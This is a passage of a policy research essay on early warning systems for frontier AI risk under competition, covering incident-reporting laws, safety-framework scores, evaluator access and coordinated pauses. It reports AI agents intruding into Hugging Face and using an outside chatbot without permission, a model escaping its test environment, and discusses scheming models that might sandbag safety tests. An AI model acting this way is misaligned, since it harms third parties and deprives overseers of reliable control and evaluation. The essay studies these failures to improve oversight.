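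President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the US government about plans to train very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it never required companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. The government withdrew the order in January 2025. California, New York and the European Union have since written their own rules, which include deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

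| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | What starts the clock | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has happened | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware of the incident | In use by companies that signed it |

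The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply, with deadlines of 5 days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days for reporting a death.

These duties cover incidents more than warnings. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A developer with an alarming test result but no incident might not have to report the result by any of these deadlines, though other rules may require it to disclose the result later.

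SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the race models, a penalty changed behaviour in a short race only if it put the prize at risk, and $1 million is very little compared with the value of leading this market. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to commit to less in them.

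### How the companies' plans scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% for a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a moderately good treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two more checked that they had treated all the companies alike. The total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

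Some of the scores correspond to the four functions of an early warning system. Identifying risks is part of risk analysis, sharing information is part of communication, and the last two columns concern the capacity to respond.

| Company | Identifying risks | Monitoring | Sharing information with other companies and governments | Pausing if safeguards fall short | Procedures for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
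| Anthropic | 26% | 51% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 39% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 24% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 23% | 24% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 22% | 3% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 18.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Anthropic did well on sharing information because it specified what it would report and to whom, while OpenAI mentioned working with governments and industry but did not say what it would tell them. NVIDIA had the highest score for incident procedures, 75%, partly because it promised regular safety drills. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none had a real process for finding kinds of danger it wasn't already looking for.

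No company scored above 50% for its promise to pause, and some of the promises' weaknesses involve competitors. Meta would stop only if its model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might not stop if a rival's model were equally dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its framework allowed it to consider how much risk a release would add to what competitors had already created. Under this clause and a similar one in OpenAI's framework, one careless developer could lower the standard for the rest.

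The scores rate documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents suggest. For example, xAI promised to share its test results but then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The ranking also depends on the method. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 20% and 21% here, but another group, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence and gave them 20% and 5%. The study acknowledges that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

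### When a test reaches its ceiling

A test can measure a model's ability only while some of the tasks are too hard for the model. METR, for instance, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and measures the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2026 the best models reached the top of this scale, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

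Suppose a model became dangerous once it could handle 64-hour tasks, and the length of task that models could handle doubled every 4 months. Both numbers are invented. A developer that needed 8 months to notice the danger and respond would set its alert at a quarter of the dangerous level, or 16 hours. But the test stops working at about that length, so after the alert the developer would know that the danger was approaching but not whether it was 7 months away or 1. Adding longer tasks to the test would help, but they take time to build because someone has to find out how long a skilled person needs for each.

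Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions have leaked into the data companies use for training. They recommend keeping tests secret, adding new questions frequently and tracking several indicators at once, since annual assessments would be too slow if progress accelerated late in the decade. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the researchers checked and revised, but the recommendations don't depend on any one forecast.

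Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant indicator of sudden progress to be how much AI research is already done by AI systems. Only the laboratories can measure this well. According to Sarma and colleagues, a laboratory may hesitate to develop or share such a measure alone because it fears its competitors and regulators' reactions. Competition can therefore weaken the monitoring as well as the response.

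InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base shared capability limits on a different measure, *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders, including rivals, can't verify them.

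A low score on a hard test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Once models do well on the test, it can no longer rule the skill out, but a high score doesn't prove that a model could do serious harm in the real world. The developer then has to decide whether to treat the uncertainty as a warning.

### An alarm before release

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. The company paused work that did not meet its stricter controls and slowed the model's development. It later placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, and in September released it with restricted cyber features.

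OpenAI acted here before it had proof and before customers had the model, which is what an early warning system is meant to make possible, and it did so while competing with several strong rivals. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race models, that no warning can make a developer slow down.

The alarm came a few weeks after the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, names both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, likewise links the pause in training that month to a model's escape from its test environment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test result alone would have led to the pause. The incident had already embarrassed the company and harmed someone else, so it was closer to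 a warning shot than to an early signal.

It is also hard to judge whether the September release met OpenAI's own standard. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework described in some detail how it would secure models at the High level, but not at the Critical level. They also found that no company had set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Restricting Astra's cyber features may have been sufficient, but a company that doesn't define what is sufficient in advance can decide it under the pressure of a launch.

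OpenAI went further with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved its planned release after internal tests in which, Reuters reported in September, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow down releases. This is probably the clearest public case of a developer shelving a product because of a test result. But the full results are not public, so outsiders can't compare this alarm with the one for GPT-6 Astra or work out what level of danger leads OpenAI to cancel a release rather than restrict it.

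### Alarms that came late

The Hugging Face intrusion began during an internal test of cyber skills, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model used only internally. Fudenberg and Koh's race model assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it, but this case shows that the assumption can fail. A warning system that checks models only before release would have started too late.

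Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was affected. On 19 July OpenAI began to trace an attack on its own infrastructure. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned they had already been cancelled, and realised the two attacks were the same incident. OpenAI (2026) told the public about the incident on 21 July.

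The table compares these delays with those in two other cases, one involving the Australian government's Medicare portal and one in which an OpenAI model in training used an outside chatbot without permission.

| Incident | What happened next | Time since the incident began |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, 16 July | 5 days |
| | OpenAI traced it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
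| | OpenAI disclosed its role, 21 July | 10 days |
| | OpenAI published a technical report, 26 August | 46 days |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | The Australian government was told, 10 September | 84 days |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour | Up to 15 minutes |
| | OpenAI stopped the run | Just under 3 hours |
| | OpenAI described the incident publicly, 25 September | 5 days |

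The first failure in the July incident was in monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, so OpenAI had no lead time left when it learned of the danger. The Record noted that OpenAI's first account did not say how long the agent had access before it was detected.

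Reporting deadlines like those in California and New York would not have helped much. They start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a slow investigation delays them too. A law that also required developers to keep and regularly search records of what their agents do would deal with this more directly.

Hugging Face also had trouble responding. According to The Record, its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. Tom's Hardware reports that the team instead used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A drill might have revealed beforehand that filters meant to stop attackers could also block defenders.

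OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI was still working out what had happened. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI for an explanation of why detection was slow.

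The Medicare case had the longest delay, at 84 days. That figure combines the time taken to discover the incident and to report it, so it doesn't show which step was slow. The case was one of several similar incidents that came to light after July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a "wave of admissions", including the hacking of an Australian government website. Anthropic and Google have also had incidents during tests, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one company.

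By September, OpenAI was noticing problems much faster. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the unauthorised use of a chatbot within 15 minutes, and that a person began to review the case 3 minutes later. But it took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI had expected it to shut down automatically, and there was confusion when it didn't. As in the Valencia floods, the failure was in the response.

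Better organisation can shorten this kind of delay without any improvement in detection. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. According to a declassified report, in its first year it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. OpenAI built a comparable system, called Control Room, for its own research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to. If Control Room fails, it blocks all such work until it is running again.

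The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own and covers only the last step. Before that, a person or monitoring software must notice the problem and decide to stop the job. This decision may take longest when the job is an expensive training run and the evidence is ambiguous, and a switch cannot speed it up. But if staff can easily restart the work, a reliable switch makes a mistaken stop less disruptive, which should also lower the action threshold.

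After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to cut off the models' internet access and had AI agents test the new barriers, which uncovered further flaws. METR and Redwood Research separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

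OpenAI also reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. This number is hard to interpret because OpenAI may have controlled its agents unusually badly, or it may have searched harder than other companies did. A developer that never looks for incidents will have none to report, so incident counts alone can make the most careful company seem the most dangerous.

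### How much competition explains

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development before safety. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit. If it is true, the late detection in July was partly a result of the race, but the delays could have other causes. A company with no competitors might also fail to predict what a new kind of agent would do, or keep poor records of what it did.

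Internal documents would be better evidence than the dates. They could show, for example, whether managers refused staff requests for stronger monitoring because it would delay a model. The lawsuit may reveal such documents. Without them, the 2026 incidents establish that the monitoring was inadequate but don't establish that competition was the cause.

The pauses show that a developer can stop work in the middle of a race, at least for a short time, but they are also difficult to interpret. An 11-day pause might do little harm to a company's position if its nearest rival is months behind, and it might even save time if the alternative is another public failure. Many of the models concern a developer giving up its position for good, which is a much greater sacrifice. Nothing that happened in 2026 tested whether a company would do that because of a warning alone.

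OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom, but the report gives no figure. A company has an obvious interest in describing its precautions as a sacrifice. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks, but said that it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. The delay therefore isn't evidence that one company's alarm slowed another, or that the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model has begun.

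OpenAI now argues for arrangements that would also bind its competitors. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of their largest training runs before continuing them. The company has also called for joint action by laboratories and for government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. These proposals would suit a company that wants to be careful without falling behind or one that wants its rivals to slow down. OpenAI says it had to decide on its pause without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

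## Designing a warning system that competitors will act on

OpenAI's rivals had to take its reasons for the September pause largely on trust. A better warning system would give each laboratory good reason to believe the others' alarms. It would also have to make honesty the most profitable choice for the laboratory raising the alarm, which is harder.

Economists call a set of rules *strategy-proof* if no participant gains by misreporting what it knows. More exactly, this has to hold for every participant:

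payoff from a truthful report ≥ payoff from any other report, whatever the truth is and whatever the others report

A sealed-bid auction meets this standard if the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 100. If she bids 120 instead, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 100 and 120, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. If she bids 80, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 80 and 100, and then she misses a bargain. So she does best to bid 100, whatever the others bid.

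Honest reporting should be a laboratory's best choice whatever its competitors do. If honesty were only an equilibrium, it might be the best choice only when everyone else was honest too, and a laboratory in a race can't count on that. In a warning system, a "report" also has to include silence, the choice of which tests to run, and the decision not to look.

### A laboratory that tests itself

The hardest case is a laboratory that chooses its own tests, sets its own alert threshold and decides what to publish. It could gain by reporting too much danger:

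- A rival that believes the warning slows down, which was worth 30 in the earlier two-laboratory example.
- New rules may follow, and a large company can usually bear them more easily than a small one.
- A frightening model sounds like a powerful one, which may attract customers. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records this accusation, aimed mainly at Elon Musk, and rejects it, partly because Musk had donated $10 million to AI safety two years before his critics first made it.

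A developer could also gain by reporting too little. It would avoid the safety project and keep its place in the market. Its rivals wouldn't learn how capable its model was, and regulators, courts and customers would have less to act on. If it had promised to pause at some threshold, it would never officially reach that threshold.

A laboratory that can choose which test to publish can usually find a true result to support either story. Suppose it runs ten independent tests and publishes one. Each test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, like the alarm in the earlier examples. A dangerous model will pass at least one test 89% of the time, and a safe model will fail at least one 65% of the time. If no result supports the story the laboratory wants, it can move the threshold or publish nothing.

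These rules fail in both directions even if the laboratory is scrupulous, because strategy-proofness depends on what a participant could gain rather than how it behaves. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* models two competing laboratories to assess how strategy-proof current early warning systems are. It finds that selective disclosure can undermine trust, and any laboratory with these freedoms can disclose selectively.

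### Scoring a warning

Even if a laboratory publishes everything, its rival still has to judge the danger from the test results. The same paper offers a simple way to score a warning, building on an existing safety case about AI scheming. *Scheming* means that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

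Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketch how such an argument could work. They divide the risk into three parts:

chance of an unacceptable outcome = chance that the model can scheme × chance that it will, if it can × chance that it then causes the outcome

A developer can argue that the first part is low because the model can't reason well enough about its own situation. It can argue that the last part is low because the model is too weak to do serious harm, or because safeguards would stop it even if it tried to get round them. Balesni and colleagues consider the science behind the middle part too immature to base a safety case on, so they use it only as supporting evidence.

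An invented example, separate from the ICML paper's own procedure, shows how this structure could help a rival judge a warning.

| Evidence so far | Can scheme | Will, if it can | Then causes the outcome | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| The model does well on a test of covert planning | 90% | 20% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Testers also get past the safeguards | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
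| The laboratory also judges the model likely to scheme | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |

A rival with access to the model could repeat the planning test and the attack on the safeguards. It could then accept the rise to 9% but set aside the rise to 36%, which rests on the laboratory's opinion. A laboratory that wants to play down the danger could also exploit this reliance on opinion. If it put the middle figure at 2%, the overall risk would be 0.9%, lower than before the bad results came in.

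Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods would very probably give badly calibrated numbers, and they don't think a safety case needs them. Such a score is therefore more useful for finding where two laboratories disagree than for settling how much danger there is. The participant with a reason to misreport may also be the model itself, since a model that can scheme might deliberately do badly on the planning test, and a scoring procedure can't fix that by itself.

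### Who runs the instruments

A laboratory that doesn't trust its rival's tests might trust tests run by a third party. The main options for a third-party tester differ in how much the tester can see and in what might bias it.

| Who runs the tests | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Everything | It gains or loses from the result |
| An embedded evaluator | Whatever the laboratory agrees to show | It needs the laboratory's continued goodwill |
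| A joint body of laboratories | Whatever every member agrees to show | Members may protect each other, or learn each other's methods |
| A government | Whatever the law requires or companies offer | It may lack staff, and a foreign rival may not believe it |

According to the ICML paper, warnings are most credible when a rival can nearly verify the evidence for itself. This favours the three outside options, since a tester with access to the leader's model can check what the rival can't. The check doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example, a claim became convincing once the rival could expose about 29% of invented alarms.

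An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's internal models and work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

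Anthropic went further than OpenAI in doing this. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing one chapter of a risk report, has the lowest and needs permission to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*), but a bank can't choose its supervisor.

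On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the access falls well short of Altman's promise. The agreements differ from Anthropic's arrangement most in scope.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
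| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models covertly subvert their developers |
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

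Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one large training run, although METR had asked to analyse internal incidents too. thezvi notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That matters for a warning system because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what the other laboratory is doing as well as what its model can do.

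Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed similarly complained that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them was Mikita Balesni, the lead author of the scheming safety case. The three may have reasons to think badly of their former employer, but they also saw some of the negotiations from inside.

An evaluator can lose its independence even if no one interferes with its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay the consultancy Accenture, the first evaluator it has named, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofit groups that would use their own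 money. These groups would still depend on the company for access, which it could decline to renew if it disliked their findings. If a common fund paid evaluators and assigned them to companies, their funding and next contract would not depend on the company under review.

Independence makes an evaluator's warnings easier to believe, but even a fully independent evaluator could be wrong, and only better tests would make its warnings more accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test groups of agents instead of single models.

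### What to share, and how fast

Warnings can affect a race differently depending on the information they carry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings at once. All would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead through its own research, and each would be equally likely to win the prize. Each laboratory's work would also add to a danger it fully shared. With three laboratories, ending the contest for the prize would by itself cut capability research to 0.33% of their computing power. Publishing everything would cut it to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule.

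That result requires every laboratory to publish all its research. A laboratory that kept some private would have a reason to speed up again, and if only American laboratories published, the United States would also have to keep foreign developers from reading the findings. Publishing everything would also give dangerous methods to anyone who wanted them. The paper treats publishing safety findings and monitoring how much computing power goes to safety as separate policies. Monitoring doesn't make any research public, so it is the easiest of these policies to reconcile with trade secrets.

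Trade secrets are already the main point of dispute. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk may also be what a company considers crucial intellectual property. A warning system could address this by giving each audience a different amount of detail. An embedded evaluator could see the evidence, a government the finding and a summary of the reasons, and rivals the warning level and the test that produced it.

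*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that an independent working group on loss of control receive early signs that a model is turning against its overseers. Reporting through a confidential channel limits leaks, but rivals then have to trust whoever runs it.

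A warning's speed matters as much as its content. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, a finding held until the end of a four-month assessment arrives one doubling late, and the alert threshold has to be half as high to compensate. An evaluator therefore needs the right to raise an alarm at once and publish its reasons later. Fast reports can also help developers show restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if a firm sees its rival's progress soon enough.

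If every laboratory had to answer the same questions every month, a blank answer would stand out, so a developer would find it much harder to hide a bad result than under voluntary testing. METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 included a questionnaire for developers, and OpenAI supplied updated answers to its key claims when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the next month.

Formal channels don't stop participants from using informal ones. *Beyond Hurwicz* (2026), a paper on mechanism design (the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for participants with private information), argues that participants who reveal that information directly to each other start a second game that the original rules can't govern. A laboratory might send the joint body a complete and honest report, then show a journalist only the most frightening page. Rules for a warning system would have to cover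 public statements about an alarm too, or at least let the evaluator correct them.

### Private or joint thresholds

Laboratories with private thresholds can remain in the hysteresis trap. This happened in the two-laboratory example, where the alarm was strong enough to justify both laboratories acting together but not either one acting alone.

With a joint threshold, each laboratory also knows where the others think the danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation was much easier when participants knew the threshold. But the threshold laboratories agree on may be wrong. If they agreed to stop at a score of 60 and the danger began at 45, they would stop too late even if all of them kept the agreement.

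Requiring agreement creates other problems. If every member has to consent, the most reluctant one effectively sets the threshold. A laboratory can also train a model to score just under the threshold, or divide one dangerous system into two that each pass. Secret and frequently changed tests make this harder, but they also make it harder for rivals to check the results. Several thresholds may work better than one, because a laboratory gains less by avoiding a limited response than by avoiding a complete stop. The Institute for Security and Technology defines five warning levels above normal for loss of control. These could serve as the thresholds, because they depend on incidents across many systems, and no single laboratory can prevent all of those incidents.

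EleutherAI, a research group, suggests watching the direction of the whole field instead of one model's score. In its mathematical model, some of the AI work used to build future AI is cooperative and the rest is uncooperative. Uncooperative work produces systems that are harder to oversee and that pass this tendency on to later systems. Cooperative work sometimes produces such systems by accident, and monitoring and repair remove some of them.

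Under the researchers' central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, above the 10% they set, somewhat arbitrarily, as the high-risk line. In the typical failing case, the share passes 20% roughly 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest cases this takes about 5 months, which would leave little time to negotiate a response.

The model also shows a limit of any threshold based on observed misbehaviour. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but for every safe path there is an unsafe one that looks almost the same, so an alarm set low enough to catch the unsafe paths would also sound on safe ones. EleutherAI recommends retesting older AI models with newer methods to find out how much the original tests missed, which would be useful even if the researchers' model turned out to be wrong. The researchers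 don't claim to have built a warning system, and they fitted their model to rough estimates, so its percentages are weak grounds for stopping anybody's work.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

How much a laboratory gains by being honest depends on the response its alarm triggers. For the two-laboratory example, the table shows the expected gain or loss from honesty for a laboratory that alone has the alarm, assuming the response is binding.

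| What an alarm sets off | Reporting a real alarm instead of hiding it | Inventing an alarm instead of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reporting laboratory starts a safety project | 26 worse | 44 worse |
| Only its rival starts one | 49 better | 31 better |
| Both start one | 23 better | 13 worse |

A laboratory has reason to report honestly only when an alarm requires both it and its rival to act, because it then shares both the protection from a real warning and the burden of a false one. Otherwise, it has reason to hide real alarms if it alone must act, or to invent false ones if only its rival must.

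A joint response works for laboratories in similar positions. But if a joint stop also freezes the market, a laboratory that was losing ground worth 20 gains 7 by inventing an alarm, and one that was gaining ground worth 25 gains about 2 by hiding a real one. A joint response therefore isn't strategy-proof for every laboratory, but it leaves inspectors less to do. If they expose half of all invented alarms and the laboratory keeps whatever it gained, a penalty of 14 is enough to deter the first laboratory, compared with 62 when only the rival responds.

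In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a joint response called *coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model shows one, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single shared auditor, or a legal requirement.

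Antitrust law is a particular obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict supply, and a joint pause restricts supply even when the motive is safety. A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal, but legislation is slow. An agreement limited to one narrow danger, with an outside body deciding when it applies, would probably be easier to defend than a general promise to slow down, and it would be easier for rivals to check.

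*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that even an agreed pause may fail if the winner's prize stays the same. It suggests liability for harm and *windfall clauses*, which are promises to share extremely large profits. Companies would find these promises easiest to make early, before they know who will win. After an alarm, the company in front would have the most to lose by signing.

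A different proposal does not fix the response in advance. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), by Jen Easterly, who directed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, calls for an AI early-warning mechanism that forces decisions before the information is complete. Every week, the federal government would bring together technical leaders from the laboratories and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign developers, and write a classified assessment. It would go to one senior White House official, who would have authority to order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

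The plan would need no new agency or law, and it draws on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competing technology companies already share information about threats. It deals well with scattered evidence, because one laboratory's odd test result may mean little until a second laboratory reports another. The plan also gives the decision to a named person, something Valencia and Armero lacked in practice.

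But a laboratory couldn't know beforehand whether its report would lead to a burden on itself, its rival or both, so it might withhold its own near misses and emphasise other companies'. Companies also cooperate more easily on cyber defence because they share an attacker, whereas in an AI race the most useful information is often about the companies themselves. If the council published in advance which findings would lead to which measures, laboratories would have a reason to report, and the council could still use its judgment on findings it hadn't anticipated.

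The US government has the beginnings of a review process. Easterly (2026), in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, describes an executive order on reviewing new models before release. President Trump signed it after abandoning a similar order hours before the planned ceremony. According to an article published by Rep. Lieu's office, agencies had finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August but had not released its wording. The reviews may still catch a dangerous model, but rival laboratories can't plan around rules they haven't seen. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for better flows of information and for more testing capacity at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

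### Ending an alarm

A laboratory is more likely to agree to a pause if it knows what would end it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader that pauses above the safe capability level waits until either safety work or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both wait for safety work and then advance together. When the alarm ends, the laboratories therefore return to a safe pace rather than to full speed.

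The length of the wait depends on how far the firms have overshot and how fast safety work advances:

wait = time spent racing past the safe level × (1 − *g*) ÷ *g*

Here *g* is the speed of safety work as a share of full development speed. If *g* is 0.5, a month of racing past the safe level requires a month of waiting. If *g* is 0.2, it requires four months. A late alarm therefore has to last longer, and laboratories will be more reluctant to respect it.

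Real laboratories can't measure the safe level directly, so somebody has to decide when it has caught up and the pause can end. A fixed date is simple to check, but the danger may outlast it, and laboratories can spend the pause preparing to speed up afterward. A condition, such as a new safety case that passes outside review, follows the danger more closely. But it brings back the incentives of the original alarm, because a laboratory that expects to lead after the pause will want to pass the review quickly, while one that needs time to catch up will keep finding faults.

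Much depends on what happens to a pause when reviewers disagree. If it continues until they accept the safety case, one stubborn member can hold up the whole industry, but if it lapses unless they renew it, a laboratory can end the pause by delaying them. A compromise would be to let the strictest measures lapse first, as each condition is met, while monitoring stays at the higher level. Ardid and colleagues' volcano alerts stayed in force until the score had been low for several days, which is a simpler way to avoid ending an alarm on one good result.

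### Developers outside the scheme

A pause that binds three companies may help a fourth that has not joined. Scott Bessent raised this objection about China, and it applies equally to a domestic company that refuses to join. The members could make their restraint conditional on what outsiders do, but they would then need to know what outsiders were doing.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could verify compliance with an international agreement to halt certain AI research. It lists 28 methods, including monitoring how developers use their chips and searching for secret projects, but some are not ready for use. Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Around half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every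 cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually need larger clusters, which are easier to find.

Several of the methods would suit a warning system that fell short of a ban:

- **Resident auditors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors at AI companies could answer to an international body instead of to the company.
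- **Signed statements from staff.** Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly attest that no forbidden work was under way. A company planning to cheat would have to persuade all of them to lie.
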